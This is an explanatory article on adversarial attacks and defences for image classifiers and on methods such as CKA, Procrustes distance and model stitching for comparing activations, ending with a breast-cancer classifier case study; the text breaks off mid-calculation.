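# How adversarial defences change a neural network's activations, and what comparing activations can and cannot show

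## Why would a defence against adversarial examples show up in a network's activations?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "lorry". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The most common is ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input, and a layer's activations together are its representation of the input. The first layer takes in the pixels and the last gives a score for each class, then the classifier picks the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that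 is large when the right class gets a low score.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes such attacks as evasion, in which the attacker changes only the input to an already trained model. A defence is any measure meant to stop these attacks from working. Researchers often compare the activations of the original and defended models to learn how a defence works, or whether it does.

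A network computes its class scores from its activations, layer by layer. So if the defended model labels an attacked picture correctly and the original model does not, their activations on that picture must differ, at least at the last layer. But activations can also change a great deal without making the classifier any harder to fool.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) count an altered input x′ as a valid adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the clean input, D is a measure of distance and the small limit ε defines what counts as a slight change. For pictures, D is often the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, so no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

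The per-pixel limit is part of the threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model and all its weights, while a black-box attacker does not but can query the model under some threat models. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They concede that a per-pixel limit is a poor match for real attackers, but it is precise, and they think a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too.

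### How small changes add up

Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and each weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. An attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the neuron's sum, so together they raise it by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0. If the sum on the clean input was −0.4, it is now 0.6, and the neuron's activation after ReLU rises from zero to 0.6.

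*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form of this argument. The sum grows by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight, so an attacker can shift the sum further in an image with more pixels, at the same ε. Random changes mostly cancel. If a coin toss decided the direction of each 0.01 change, the sum would typically shift by only about 0.03, which is 0.001 times the square root of 1,000. Training on random noise is therefore a poor defence. In the paper's test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained with noise of ±ε on every pixel still got 86.2% of attacked digits wrong, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

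Attacking a whole network requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction in a single step, giving x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and brings the picture back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside.

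The worked sum is exact for one neuron before its ReLU but only suggestive for a deep network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account directly. A ReLU network behaves linearly as long as no neuron switches on or off, so one can count the linear regions between a clean picture and its FGSM counterpart. The two pictures lay in different regions, and the FGSM direction crossed more boundaries than a random direction did. That counts against "too linear" as the full explanation of adversarial examples. Each boundary is a neuron switching on or off, so the result also means that moving in the FGSM direction caused more of these switches than moving in a random one.

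### Scoring a defence

The usual measure of a defence is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured 50.0% for a defended CIFAR-10 network under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Because a stronger attack can lower the score, any measured figure is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

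An attack may also fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. For instance, the defence may make gradients useless to the attacker while the adversarial examples remain (gradient masking). This is why researchers insist on testing defences with adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who knows every detail of it and is restricted only by the threat model. Such attacks are hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

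Defences have improved since then, but only partly. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models. Its 98 CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 limit average 87.49% accuracy on clean pictures and 53.44% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) predict that accuracy under attack will plateau near 90%. They estimate that people would do no better, because some attacks within the limit produce a picture that no longer matches its label. A large shift in activations on those pictures is not a fault in the network.

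### Where a defence can act

In an early survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Akhtar and Mian (2018) sorted defences into those that modify the training or the input, those that modify the network, and those that add an outside model and leave the network intact. Bunzel lists adversarial training, preprocessing and detectors. The stage between pixels and label at which a defence acts matters for comparing activations because it determines which activations the defence can change.

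Adversarial training acts on the weights. It trains the network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns, and Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as a single objective:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a training picture with label y, δ for a change to the picture, S for the changes that the threat model allows, L for the loss, and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's task of finding the worst allowed change, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed pictures. Old adversarial examples become less effective as the weights change, so the procedure keeps making new ones. Training on a fixed set made beforehand is a weaker defence, since an attacker can make new examples against the finished network. A weak inner attack also weakens the defence. Mądry and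 colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large ε had no robustness to PGD.

Adversarial training can change every weight in a network, so it can alter any layer's activations on any input. At least the output activations must change on some clean inputs. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which scored 94.9% on clean test pictures, with an adversarially trained one, which scored 87.6%. The two networks must classify at least 7.3% of those pictures differently, so their final-layer activations must also differ on those pictures.

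Adversarial training cannot change the input, so the whole perturbation still reaches the first layer. The network has to damp it somewhere before the class scores, but the training objective does not determine where, because it constrains only the loss at the output.

Steady activations are also not enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up giving every picture the same class. No attack can change such a network's answer, but the network is useless. Goodfellow and colleagues had a related problem when they perturbed hidden layers instead of pixels during training. In networks with no upper bound on their activations, the activations grew very large, which left the perturbation small by comparison. Measuring those activations before and after training would have shown a large change.

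Cleaning defences change the data passing through a network but leave its weights alone. Some alter the picture before it reaches the classifier. JPEG compression is one example. Akhtar and Mian also describe extra layers, placed in front of a frozen classifier, that learn to alter an attacked picture so that the classifier gives it the same label as the clean one. The classifier still maps pixels to activations in the same way, so its activations on an attacked picture change only because the cleaning changes the picture. If the cleaning were perfect, they would equal the activations on the clean picture. The classifier also keeps its own weaknesses, so an attacker needs only a perturbation that survives the cleaning. Akhtar and Mian cite work that found such perturbations for JPEG compression.

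The cleaning step can also sit inside the network. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) froze an adversarially trained network and inserted an operator before each activation function. For each channel (a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the picture), they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set. The operator replaces any value within ασ of μ with μ, and leaves other values unchanged. They chose α by search. The rationale is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. On CIFAR-10 the operator raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, the top entry in Bunzel's count, with clean accuracy nearly unchanged. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a newer plug-in for adversarially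 trained networks, with gains under several attacks and a modest loss on clean pictures.

Inserting layers into a network doesn't change the activations of any layer that comes before the first inserted one, whatever the input, so a difference there would point to a mistake in the experiment.

A detector is separate from the classifier. It flags suspect inputs but leaves the classifier's weights, and therefore its activations, unchanged. Subtracting the original activations from the defended ones gives zero whether or not the detector works. To work, a detector needs a difference that already exists between clean and adversarial inputs in the original model. SafetyNet, one of the designs in Akhtar and Mian's survey, relies on the hypothesis that adversarial examples produce different patterns of ReLU activations in late layers than clean pictures do, and a separate classifier learns to tell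 the patterns apart. The detector doesn't correct the network's wrong label, so the system can only reject it.

### The four conditions

Two models and two kinds of input give four sets of activations, and each pair of sets answers a different question.

| Pair | Question |
|---|---|
| Original model, clean against adversarial inputs | What does the attack do inside the undefended network? |
| Defended model, clean against adversarial inputs | How much of that disturbance is left, and in which layers? |
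| Clean inputs, original against defended model | What does the defence alter when nobody is attacking? |
| Adversarial inputs, original against defended model | Where do the two models part ways on attacked pictures? |
| Original model on clean inputs against defended model on adversarial inputs | Does the defence restore the activations that the attack disturbed? |
| Original model on adversarial inputs against defended model on clean inputs | Little on its own, since the model and the input both change and neither state is a goal |

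Asking whether a defence restores activations works best for cleaning defences, because both sets of activations come from the same weights. After retraining, a given neuron may have a different function, so subtracting one network's activations from the other's means little. Researchers instead use similarity measures that compare whole representations.

The choice of pictures also matters. The adversarially trained network that Cianfarani and colleagues studied had a robust accuracy of 98.2% on its training pictures but 44.2% on test pictures. Activations from attacked training pictures would therefore almost all come from cases where the network resisted the attack, even though it misclassifies most new pictures under attack.

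The word "adversarial" can mislead, because a picture is adversarial for a particular model, and one made against the original model may not be adversarial for the defended one. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. It scored 86.0% on seven-step PGD examples made against an ordinarily trained copy, but only 50.0% on seven-step PGD examples made against itself.

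Goodfellow and colleagues had seen something similar on MNIST with FGSM. Examples made against the original model gave an error rate of 89.4% on that model but only 19.6% on the adversarially trained one. Examples made against the trained model gave error rates of 17.9% on that model and 40.9% on the original. Oddly, the trained model did slightly worse on examples made against the original model than on those made against itself. An attacker who knows both models can use either set, so the 17.9% understated the trained model's vulnerability, and single-step FGSM was evidently not finding the worst case.

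Suppose a researcher attacks the original model once, saves the pictures and runs them through both networks. Many of those pictures are close to ordinary for the defended network, so its activations on them will probably lie near its activations on clean pictures. The defence will then seem to have made the network more stable, even if a direct attack would still disrupt it. This design is still useful because both models receive identical inputs, so any difference in activations comes from the models. To learn how the defended network behaves under attack, the researcher has to make new examples against it, using an attack adapted to the defence. The two models then receive different pictures, which will cause part of any difference between their activations.

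## How can two sets of activations be compared?

Suppose a researcher runs the same n pictures through the original and defended models and records one layer's activations from each model in a table, with a row for each picture and a column for each neuron. The two tables will almost never match exactly, so any similarity measure has to ignore some differences. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) classifies measures by which changes to a table leave the score the same. The mildest such change is renumbering the neurons. A rotation replaces the neurons with mixtures of themselves but preserves the distance between any two pictures' activations. An invertible linear map can also stretch and skew those distances, as long as a second map could undo it. Because a measure cannot detect changes that leave its score the same, the choice of measure partly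 determines the result.

An example with two neurons in one layer and four pictures is small enough to work through by hand. The activations are measured before ReLU, so they can be negative.

| Picture | Original | Neurons swapped | Rotated by 45° | Second neuron deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, −1.41) | (1, 0) |
| C | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) | (−1, 0) |
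| D | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Swapping and rotating lose no information, because adjusting the next layer's weights could recover the original values. Deleting a neuron removes the difference between pictures A and B, so they produce the same activations in every later layer.

### Neuron by neuron

The simplest comparison is to subtract one table from the other. This is valid when the weights are frozen, because each neuron then has the same incoming and outgoing weights in both tables. It therefore works for a single network on clean and attacked pictures, a classifier with a cleaning step in front of it, and the later layers of a network with an inserted operator such as MeanSparse.

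Even then, the result depends on how a researcher summarises the differences. In the example, each neuron's average over the four pictures is zero in all four versions, so comparing average activations would miss even the deletion. Averaging the size of the change on each picture would detect it. The researcher also needs to compare each change with the neuron's usual variation, because a shift of 0.5 is large for a neuron that usually varies by 0.1 and trivial for one that usually varies by 10.

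Visual tools can show the whole spread of values instead of an average. *NeuralDivergence* (Park, Hohman and Chau, 2019) describes an interactive display that draws a horizontal bar for each neuron, darker where more pictures produce that activation. The user picks layers, classes and a pair of clean and attacked pictures, then sorts the neurons, for example by their activation on the attacked picture. In the worked scenario, an attacker changes one pixel of a cat picture, and a VGG16 network (a standard image classifier) with 93% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 labels it a dog. In the last two layers, the attacked picture's activations are far from those of most dogs, while the clean picture's are close to those of most cats. The imagined user wonders whether that gap could reveal attacks. This is a reasonable guess, but Park and colleagues offer the scenario as an illustration of the tool, and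 a single example isn't enough to tell how often the gap appears.

Retraining undermines neuron-by-neuron comparison because hidden neurons have no natural order. If two neurons in a layer trade places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the network computes exactly what it did before. Swapping the two neurons in the example changes the activation at each position by 2 on pictures B and C, though the layer carries the same information. There is therefore no reason to expect neuron 17 to have the same function in two networks trained from different random weights. If adversarial training starts from the original model's weights, the numbering may still largely match, but a researcher would have to check that. The same caution applies to any score that ranks individual neurons, such as the neuron impact score used on a medical classifier.

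Counting active neurons avoids part of the problem. In the original table, two neurons are positive on picture A, one on B, one on C and none on D. The swap doesn't change those counts, but the rotation changes them to one, zero, one and zero. A count can also stay the same while a different set of neurons becomes active, and identifying which ones switched again depends on the numbering.

Another option is to use the data to match the neurons. Correlation matching, described in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, correlates every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other across the pictures, pairs the neurons that correlate best and averages the correlations of the pairs. This gives 1 for the swapped layer but only 0.71 for the rotated one, where each new neuron carries part of two old ones. Real networks seem closer to the rotated case, and their neurons may be even harder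 to match. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) cites a search for groups of neurons in two networks whose activations could be reproduced from each other by weighted sums. In intermediate layers, even the largest such groups were very small.

### Comparing the pictures instead of the neurons

Kornblith and colleagues get round the matching problem by asking which pictures a layer represents alike. For each network, they take the dot product of the activations for every pair of pictures, which is large when both pictures activate the layer strongly and in the same pattern. Swapping or rotating the neurons changes the activations but none of the dot products. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores how well the two sets of dot products agree. Its linear form, which is the usual one, is

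CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

after subtracting each column's mean. Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula multiplies neurons by neurons instead of pictures by pictures, but the two sums are equal.

In the example, the columns of X are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and both already average zero. XᵀX has 4s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √32, or about 5.66. For the swapped layer, YᵀX has its two 4s off the diagonal, and its squared norm is 32, so CKA is 32 / (5.66 × 5.66) = 1. Removing the second neuron leaves only one 4 in YᵀX, so its squared norm is 16, and YᵀY has a norm of 4. CKA is then 16 / (5.66 × 4) = 0.71. It drops because the dot products between pictures have changed. The dot product of pictures A and B was 0, as for two unrelated patterns, but now equals the dot product of A with itself.

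Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older statistical method, goes further and ignores any invertible linear map, since the next layer could undo that too. Kornblith and colleagues prove that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are pictures, any measure of this type gives the same score to every table of full rank, whatever the network. They also argue that a measure should take account of the relative size of different directions, because training is itself sensitive to stretching. As a check, they trained ten copies of a ten-layer network from different random weights and tried to identify each layer's counterpart in another copy by picking the most similar layer. Linear CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and CCA 1.4% or 10.6%, depending on the version. The gap was particular to that convolutional network, since all the measures did reasonably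 well on Transformers, a different architecture.

Because CKA keeps relative size, directions with a lot of variation dominate the score. Suppose the second neuron in the example took the values ±0.1 instead of ±1. Deleting it would give a CKA above 0.9999, even if the network's decision depended on that neuron. A defence that removes small variations, as MeanSparse does, could therefore leave CKA close to 1.

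The orthogonal Procrustes distance lines the two representations up directly. It looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings X as close as possible to Y:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗)

The last term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions). If one layer has fewer neurons, its table is padded with columns of zeros. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) notes that the squared distance lies between 0 and 2 when both tables are centred and scaled to norm 1. The swapped and rotated layers are at distance 0 from the original. For the layer with the deleted neuron, the nuclear norm is 0.71, so the squared distance is 2 − 2 × 0.71, or about 0.59.

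Unlike CKA, Procrustes is a true distance, so the distance between two models is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. That helps when a study compares an original model with several defended ones. Some papers convert the distance into a similarity. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025), a study of adversarially trained networks, uses (2 − d)/2, where d is the Procrustes distance and a score of 1 is a perfect match. With tables scaled to norm 1, d cannot exceed √2, so the score as written cannot fall below about 0.29, and a similarity of 0.4 is close to the minimum.

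Both measures summarise the whole layout of the pictures. Nearest-neighbour Jaccard similarity considers only each picture's immediate surroundings. For picture i, let N(i) be the k pictures whose activations are closest to its own in the original model, and N′(i) the same for the defended model. The score is the average over all pictures of

|N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / |N(i) ∪ N′(i)|

that is, the number of neighbours in both sets divided by the number in either. If k is 10 and the two models agree on six neighbours of a picture, the sets hold 14 pictures between them and that picture scores 6/14, or 0.43. In their work on robust models, Klabunde and colleagues use k = 10 and judge closeness by the angle between centred activations. Jaccard similarity can stay high when a defence moves whole groups of pictures apart without mixing them, and it can drop when small shifts reorder close neighbours that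 CKA hardly registers.

With centring and scaling, all three scores stay the same under rotation, reflection, a uniform shift and a uniform change of scale. If a defence doubled every activation in a layer, none of the scores would change, though subtraction would show the difference. Scale was the important change in Goodfellow and colleagues' networks, whose activations grew until the perturbation was small by comparison. Rescaling single neurons, however, may change all three scores even when the network's outputs stay the same. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves that such changes can shift similarity scores over a wide range.

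### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can make use of another's representation. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, connect the front layers of a network B to the back layers of a network A through one simple new layer s. They freeze everything else and train s on the original task. The result is a stitching penalty:

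penalty = min over s of L(A_back ∘ s ∘ B_front) − L(A)

where L is the loss or error rate and ∘ means that the output of the part on the right feeds the part on the left. In a convolutional network, s is a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels in the same way at every place in the picture.

The joining layer is necessary but has to be simple. Without it, two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would fail the test. Retraining the whole back half would be too lenient, and Bansal and colleagues found that it could fail to distinguish a trained front half from a random one. They therefore also stitched a random front half to a trained network as a control. The penalty was high, especially at late layers, so the joining layer could not by itself make up for the untrained half.

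Unlike the scores above, stitching measures whether one network can use another's activations to do its task. Suppose the network in the example has to report whether the first neuron is positive. Deleting the second neuron then doesn't reduce accuracy, so the penalty is zero. If the network has to report whether the second neuron is positive, no joining layer can restore the missing information, and accuracy falls to 50%. CKA is 0.71 in both cases. The penalty is also easier to interpret. A penalty of 3% means three more mistakes per hundred pictures, whereas nobody can say what the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and one of 0.9 means. Stitching can also give different results in each direction, because network A may be able to use B's front half when B can't use A's.

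Bansal and colleagues stitched together networks that had the same architecture but different random starting weights, and this added at most 3% error. CKA between such networks varied and was sometimes near 0. They count this in favour of stitching, but partly because they expect good networks to learn similar things, so the evidence is weaker than a comparison against a known answer would be.

A low penalty means only that some simple map makes the two halves work together. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) obtained high accuracy even between layers at very different depths, and they suspect that training the joining layer sometimes produces a new representation that happens to work. Another option is to fit s by least squares so that its output matches the activations that A's back half normally receives. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*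 (2021) compares this direct matching with stitching trained on the task. Direct matching is a closer test of whether the activations are alike, but it again gives weight to differences that are irrelevant to the task.

When we study a defence, the pictures used to compute L matter as much as the joining layer. A low penalty on clean pictures shows that the original back half can use the defended front half's output when there is no attack. To learn anything about robustness, we would have to attack the stitched network itself.

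### Comparing features

All these methods treat a layer's activations as they come. But a layer may represent more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions in activation space (superposition), and then a single neuron responds to several unrelated properties of the picture. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a basic version. For a picture whose activations in the layer are x, it computes

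z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)
x′ = W_dec z
loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The code z has more entries than the layer has neurons. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form a dictionary. The reconstruction x′ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry in z. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large codes and so pushes most entries to zero. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. In this version W_dec is the transpose of W_enc. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

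Picture A in the example has the activations (1, 1). A dictionary with one direction of length 1 along each neuron represents it with the code (1, 1), for a penalty of 2λ. A single direction of length 1 along the diagonal represents it with one entry of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The same is true of the other three pictures, so the dictionary that reproduces all four exactly with the lowest penalty has four diagonal directions, one for each picture. Two on-off properties, one per neuron, describe the same data just as well, but the four-feature dictionary has a lower loss because the penalty tends to be smaller when fewer features are active at once. A feature in the dictionary therefore need not be one that the network uses.

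If the network's weights stay frozen, a researcher can use one autoencoder for both sets of activations and compare them feature by feature. The researcher also needs to check the reconstruction error on attacked pictures, because a dictionary learned from clean activations may fit the attacked ones badly. If the network is retrained, the original and retrained networks each need their own autoencoder, and the features in the two dictionaries, like the neurons in the two networks, have no shared order.

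Bereska and colleagues count features instead of matching them between networks. They take each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many pictures, compute the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and call F = eᴴ the number of effective features. Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one of them takes 97% and the others 1% each, F is about 1.2. They measure superposition by dividing F by the number of neurons, so four equal features in two neurons give 4/2 = 2. In toy models with known features, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount. It lets them compare ordinary and adversarially trained networks of the same design, although two networks can have the same count and represent entirely different things.

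### Inputs, sample size and layers

CKA, Procrustes and Jaccard all require each row of X and the corresponding row of Y to come from the same picture. Adversarial examples made separately against each model only partly meet this requirement, because corresponding rows come from the same source picture but have different perturbations.

The number of pictures also affects the scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA between two unrelated representations is above zero and grows with the ratio of neurons to pictures. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns of spurious similarity from this ratio. For two layers of 512 independent neurons with equal variance, the CKA expected by chance is about 0.05 with 10,000 pictures and 0.34 with 1,000. This effect is much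 smaller for neighbour-based measures. With n pictures, two unrelated representations are expected to share a fraction k/(n − 1) of each picture's k nearest neighbours, or 0.001 for ten neighbours among 10,000 pictures.

Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by shuffling the rows of one table, so that the pictures no longer correspond, and recomputing the score many times. A real score is informative only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. They set scores below that threshold to zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1.

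Shuffling gives a baseline for unrelated networks, but two classifiers trained on the same pictures are related. To attribute a difference to a defence, one also needs to compare two undefended networks that differ only in their random starting weights. If CKA is 0.7 between the undefended and defended networks, and also 0.7 between two undefended networks, the score is no evidence that the defence changed anything.

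A researcher also has to choose which layers to compare. Klabunde and colleagues compared their robust models at the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. A researcher can instead compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and draw the scores as a heatmap, with the original model's layers along one side, the defended model's along the other, and brighter cells showing higher CKA. If the networks process pictures in similar stages, a bright diagonal runs across the grid. If the diagonal fades after the fourth layer, the representations are similar up to that layer and differ afterwards. A bright line off the diagonal would mean that one network reaches a similar representation earlier than the other.

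Some heatmap patterns have nothing to do with a defence. In residual networks, shortcuts carry a block's input past its layers and add it to the block's output. Kornblith and colleagues found a grid pattern in these networks, because the layers after each addition resemble one another while those inside the blocks do not. In a network eight times deeper than their basic one, more than half the layers looked very similar to the last. To check this, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were indeed adding little.

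Both axes of a similarity plot can show training time instead of depth. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (Sharon and Dar, 2024) compares a single layer with itself at different points over 4,000 passes through the training data. Bright blocks along the diagonal mark periods when the representation stayed much the same, and the borders between blocks mark faster change. A similar plot for adversarial training would show when a layer's representation became different from the one it started with.

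Picking the highest score from a heatmap introduces a bias. Two networks with 18 layers each have 324 pairs of layers, and the highest of 324 scores will be high partly by luck. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by comparing it with the highest score from each grid computed on shuffled data.

| Method | Question answered | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron-by-neuron difference | How much did each neuron's activation change on each picture? | Meaningless if retraining has changed what each neuron does |
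| Count of active neurons | How many neurons respond to a picture? | Different neurons can give the same count |
| Correlation matching | Does each neuron have a counterpart in the other network? | Information that has spread over several neurons |
| Linear CKA | Do the two layers represent the same pictures as alike? | Directions with little variation, and overall scale |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | How far apart are the layers after the best rotation? | Overall scale, once the tables have norm 1 |
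| Nearest-neighbour Jaccard | Does each picture keep the same close neighbours? | The arrangement of pictures beyond the k nearest |
| Model stitching | Can one network's back half use the other's front half? | Differences that the joining layer can repair or the task doesn't need |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which features are active, and how many? | Whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and whether the network uses its features |

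## What did comparing three defences on one medical classifier show?

In *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024) applied three kinds of defence to a breast-cancer classifier and drew its activations as graphs. They retrained part of the classifier, cleaned the data passing through it, and added a detector beside it. The work is older than its 2024 date suggests, since the journal version appeared in 2022 and most of the results on adversarial examples go back to a 2020 conference paper. With one dataset, one architecture and three basic attacks, the study is a poor guide to how well defences work today. But all three defences were applied to the same classifier, so a difference between two graphs of the same picture should come either from the defence or from the way the graphs are made.

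### The classifier and the defences

The classifier decides whether a microscope image of a small patch of breast tissue contains cancer. Its first part is VGG16, a pretrained network that turns each image into a list of features. Its second part is dense, so every neuron receives input from all the neurons in the previous layer. This part has an input layer that holds VGG16's features, one hidden layer, and two output neurons, one for each class.

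Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues attacked the classifier with FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in smaller steps. They call an adversarial example "known" if they made it before building the defence, and "new" if they made it against the defended model.

For the retraining defence, they added known adversarial examples to the training images and retrained the dense layers, keeping VGG16 frozen. They call this adversarial training, but it is the weaker form of that defence because the set of examples is fixed.

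They used autoencoders for cleaning. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this kind has a narrow layer, and it learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through that layer. The narrow layer can't hold everything, so fine detail tends to be lost, ideally including the perturbation. The initial autoencoder cleans the picture before it reaches VGG16, and the middle autoencoder cleans the features that pass from VGG16 to the dense part. Neither changes the classifier's own weights. The conference paper, *Deep Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues, 2020), also describes a variant that keeps only the compressing half of the middle autoencoder and trains a new dense part on its output.

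The detector, called prediction similarity, relies on many attacks submitting a long series of nearly identical pictures. It logs the user, the picture, and the predicted class with its probability. It also logs the distance to the most similar earlier picture, the number of earlier pictures within a set distance, and how often the probability of the class has dropped. If the log looks suspicious, the system returns the other class so that the attacker believes the attack has already worked.

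### How well each defence worked

| Defence | Accuracy on clean pictures | Known adversarial examples blocked | New adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | – | – |
| Retraining on a fixed set | 84.3% | 90% | Easy to find |
| Middle autoencoder | 82.4% | 60.4% | Some visibly altered |
| Initial autoencoder | 70.0% | 70.5% | Some visibly altered |
| Prediction similarity | 85.1% | 0% | Search detected 99.5% of the time |

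Retraining blocked more of the known examples than the other defences did, with little loss of clean accuracy. (The conference paper gives 92.0%, averaged over three runs.) However, the retrained model was trained on these examples, so the share it blocked partly measures how well it learned them. The variant with a new dense part blocked 64.3% and had a clean accuracy of 82.1%, close to the middle autoencoder on both measures.

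The classifier with the initial autoencoder scored 70.0%, which may be worse than answering "no cancer" every time. *Effective SMOTE boost with deep learning for IDC identification in whole-slide images* reports that 71.6% of the 277,524 patches in the same dataset show no cancer. If the test set has the same mix, always answering "no cancer" would score 71.6%.

That makes the 70.5% hard to interpret as well. The classifier does about equally well on known adversarial examples and on clean pictures. The autoencoder may remove nearly all of the perturbation, along with a lot of useful detail. Or the classifier may now label most patches "no cancer" and be right whenever that is the true label. Separate accuracy figures for the two classes would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't give any.

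The paper gives a percentage for new adversarial examples only for the detector. It reports that new examples against the autoencoders were harder to obtain and that some had visible perturbations, which suggests that the attacks needed larger changes. But Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues state no limit on perturbation size, so they can't report robust accuracy under one, and we can't tell how much harder the attacker's task became. We also don't know whether an attack better adapted to the defences would have found smaller perturbations.

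### The graphs and the impact score

Each graph shows how the dense part processes one picture. Neurons are dots, and lines connect each neuron to those it feeds in the next layer. The dense part has 770 of the classifier's 4,694 neurons. The researchers left out the rest because studying the whole network would have taken far more work, and because VGG16 was not trained specifically for this task. Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues explain in a follow-up, *Topological safeguard for evasion attack interpreting the neural networks' behavior* (2024), that the graphs omit neurons with an activation of zero.

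The colour of each dot stands for the neuron's "impact", which they define as

Impact = Output − Σ Inputᵢ

where each Inputᵢ is the activation of a neuron in the previous layer multiplied by the weight of the connection. They interpret a positive value as a positive influence on the prediction and a negative value as a negative one.

A short calculation, which the paper doesn't include, casts doubt on that interpretation. Let s be the sum of a neuron's weighted inputs and b its bias, a constant that the neuron adds to the sum. The follow-up confirms that this classifier's dense part used ReLU, so the neuron's output is s + b if that is positive and zero otherwise. This gives

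Impact = (s + b) − s = b, if the neuron is active
Impact = 0 − s = −s, if the neuron is inactive

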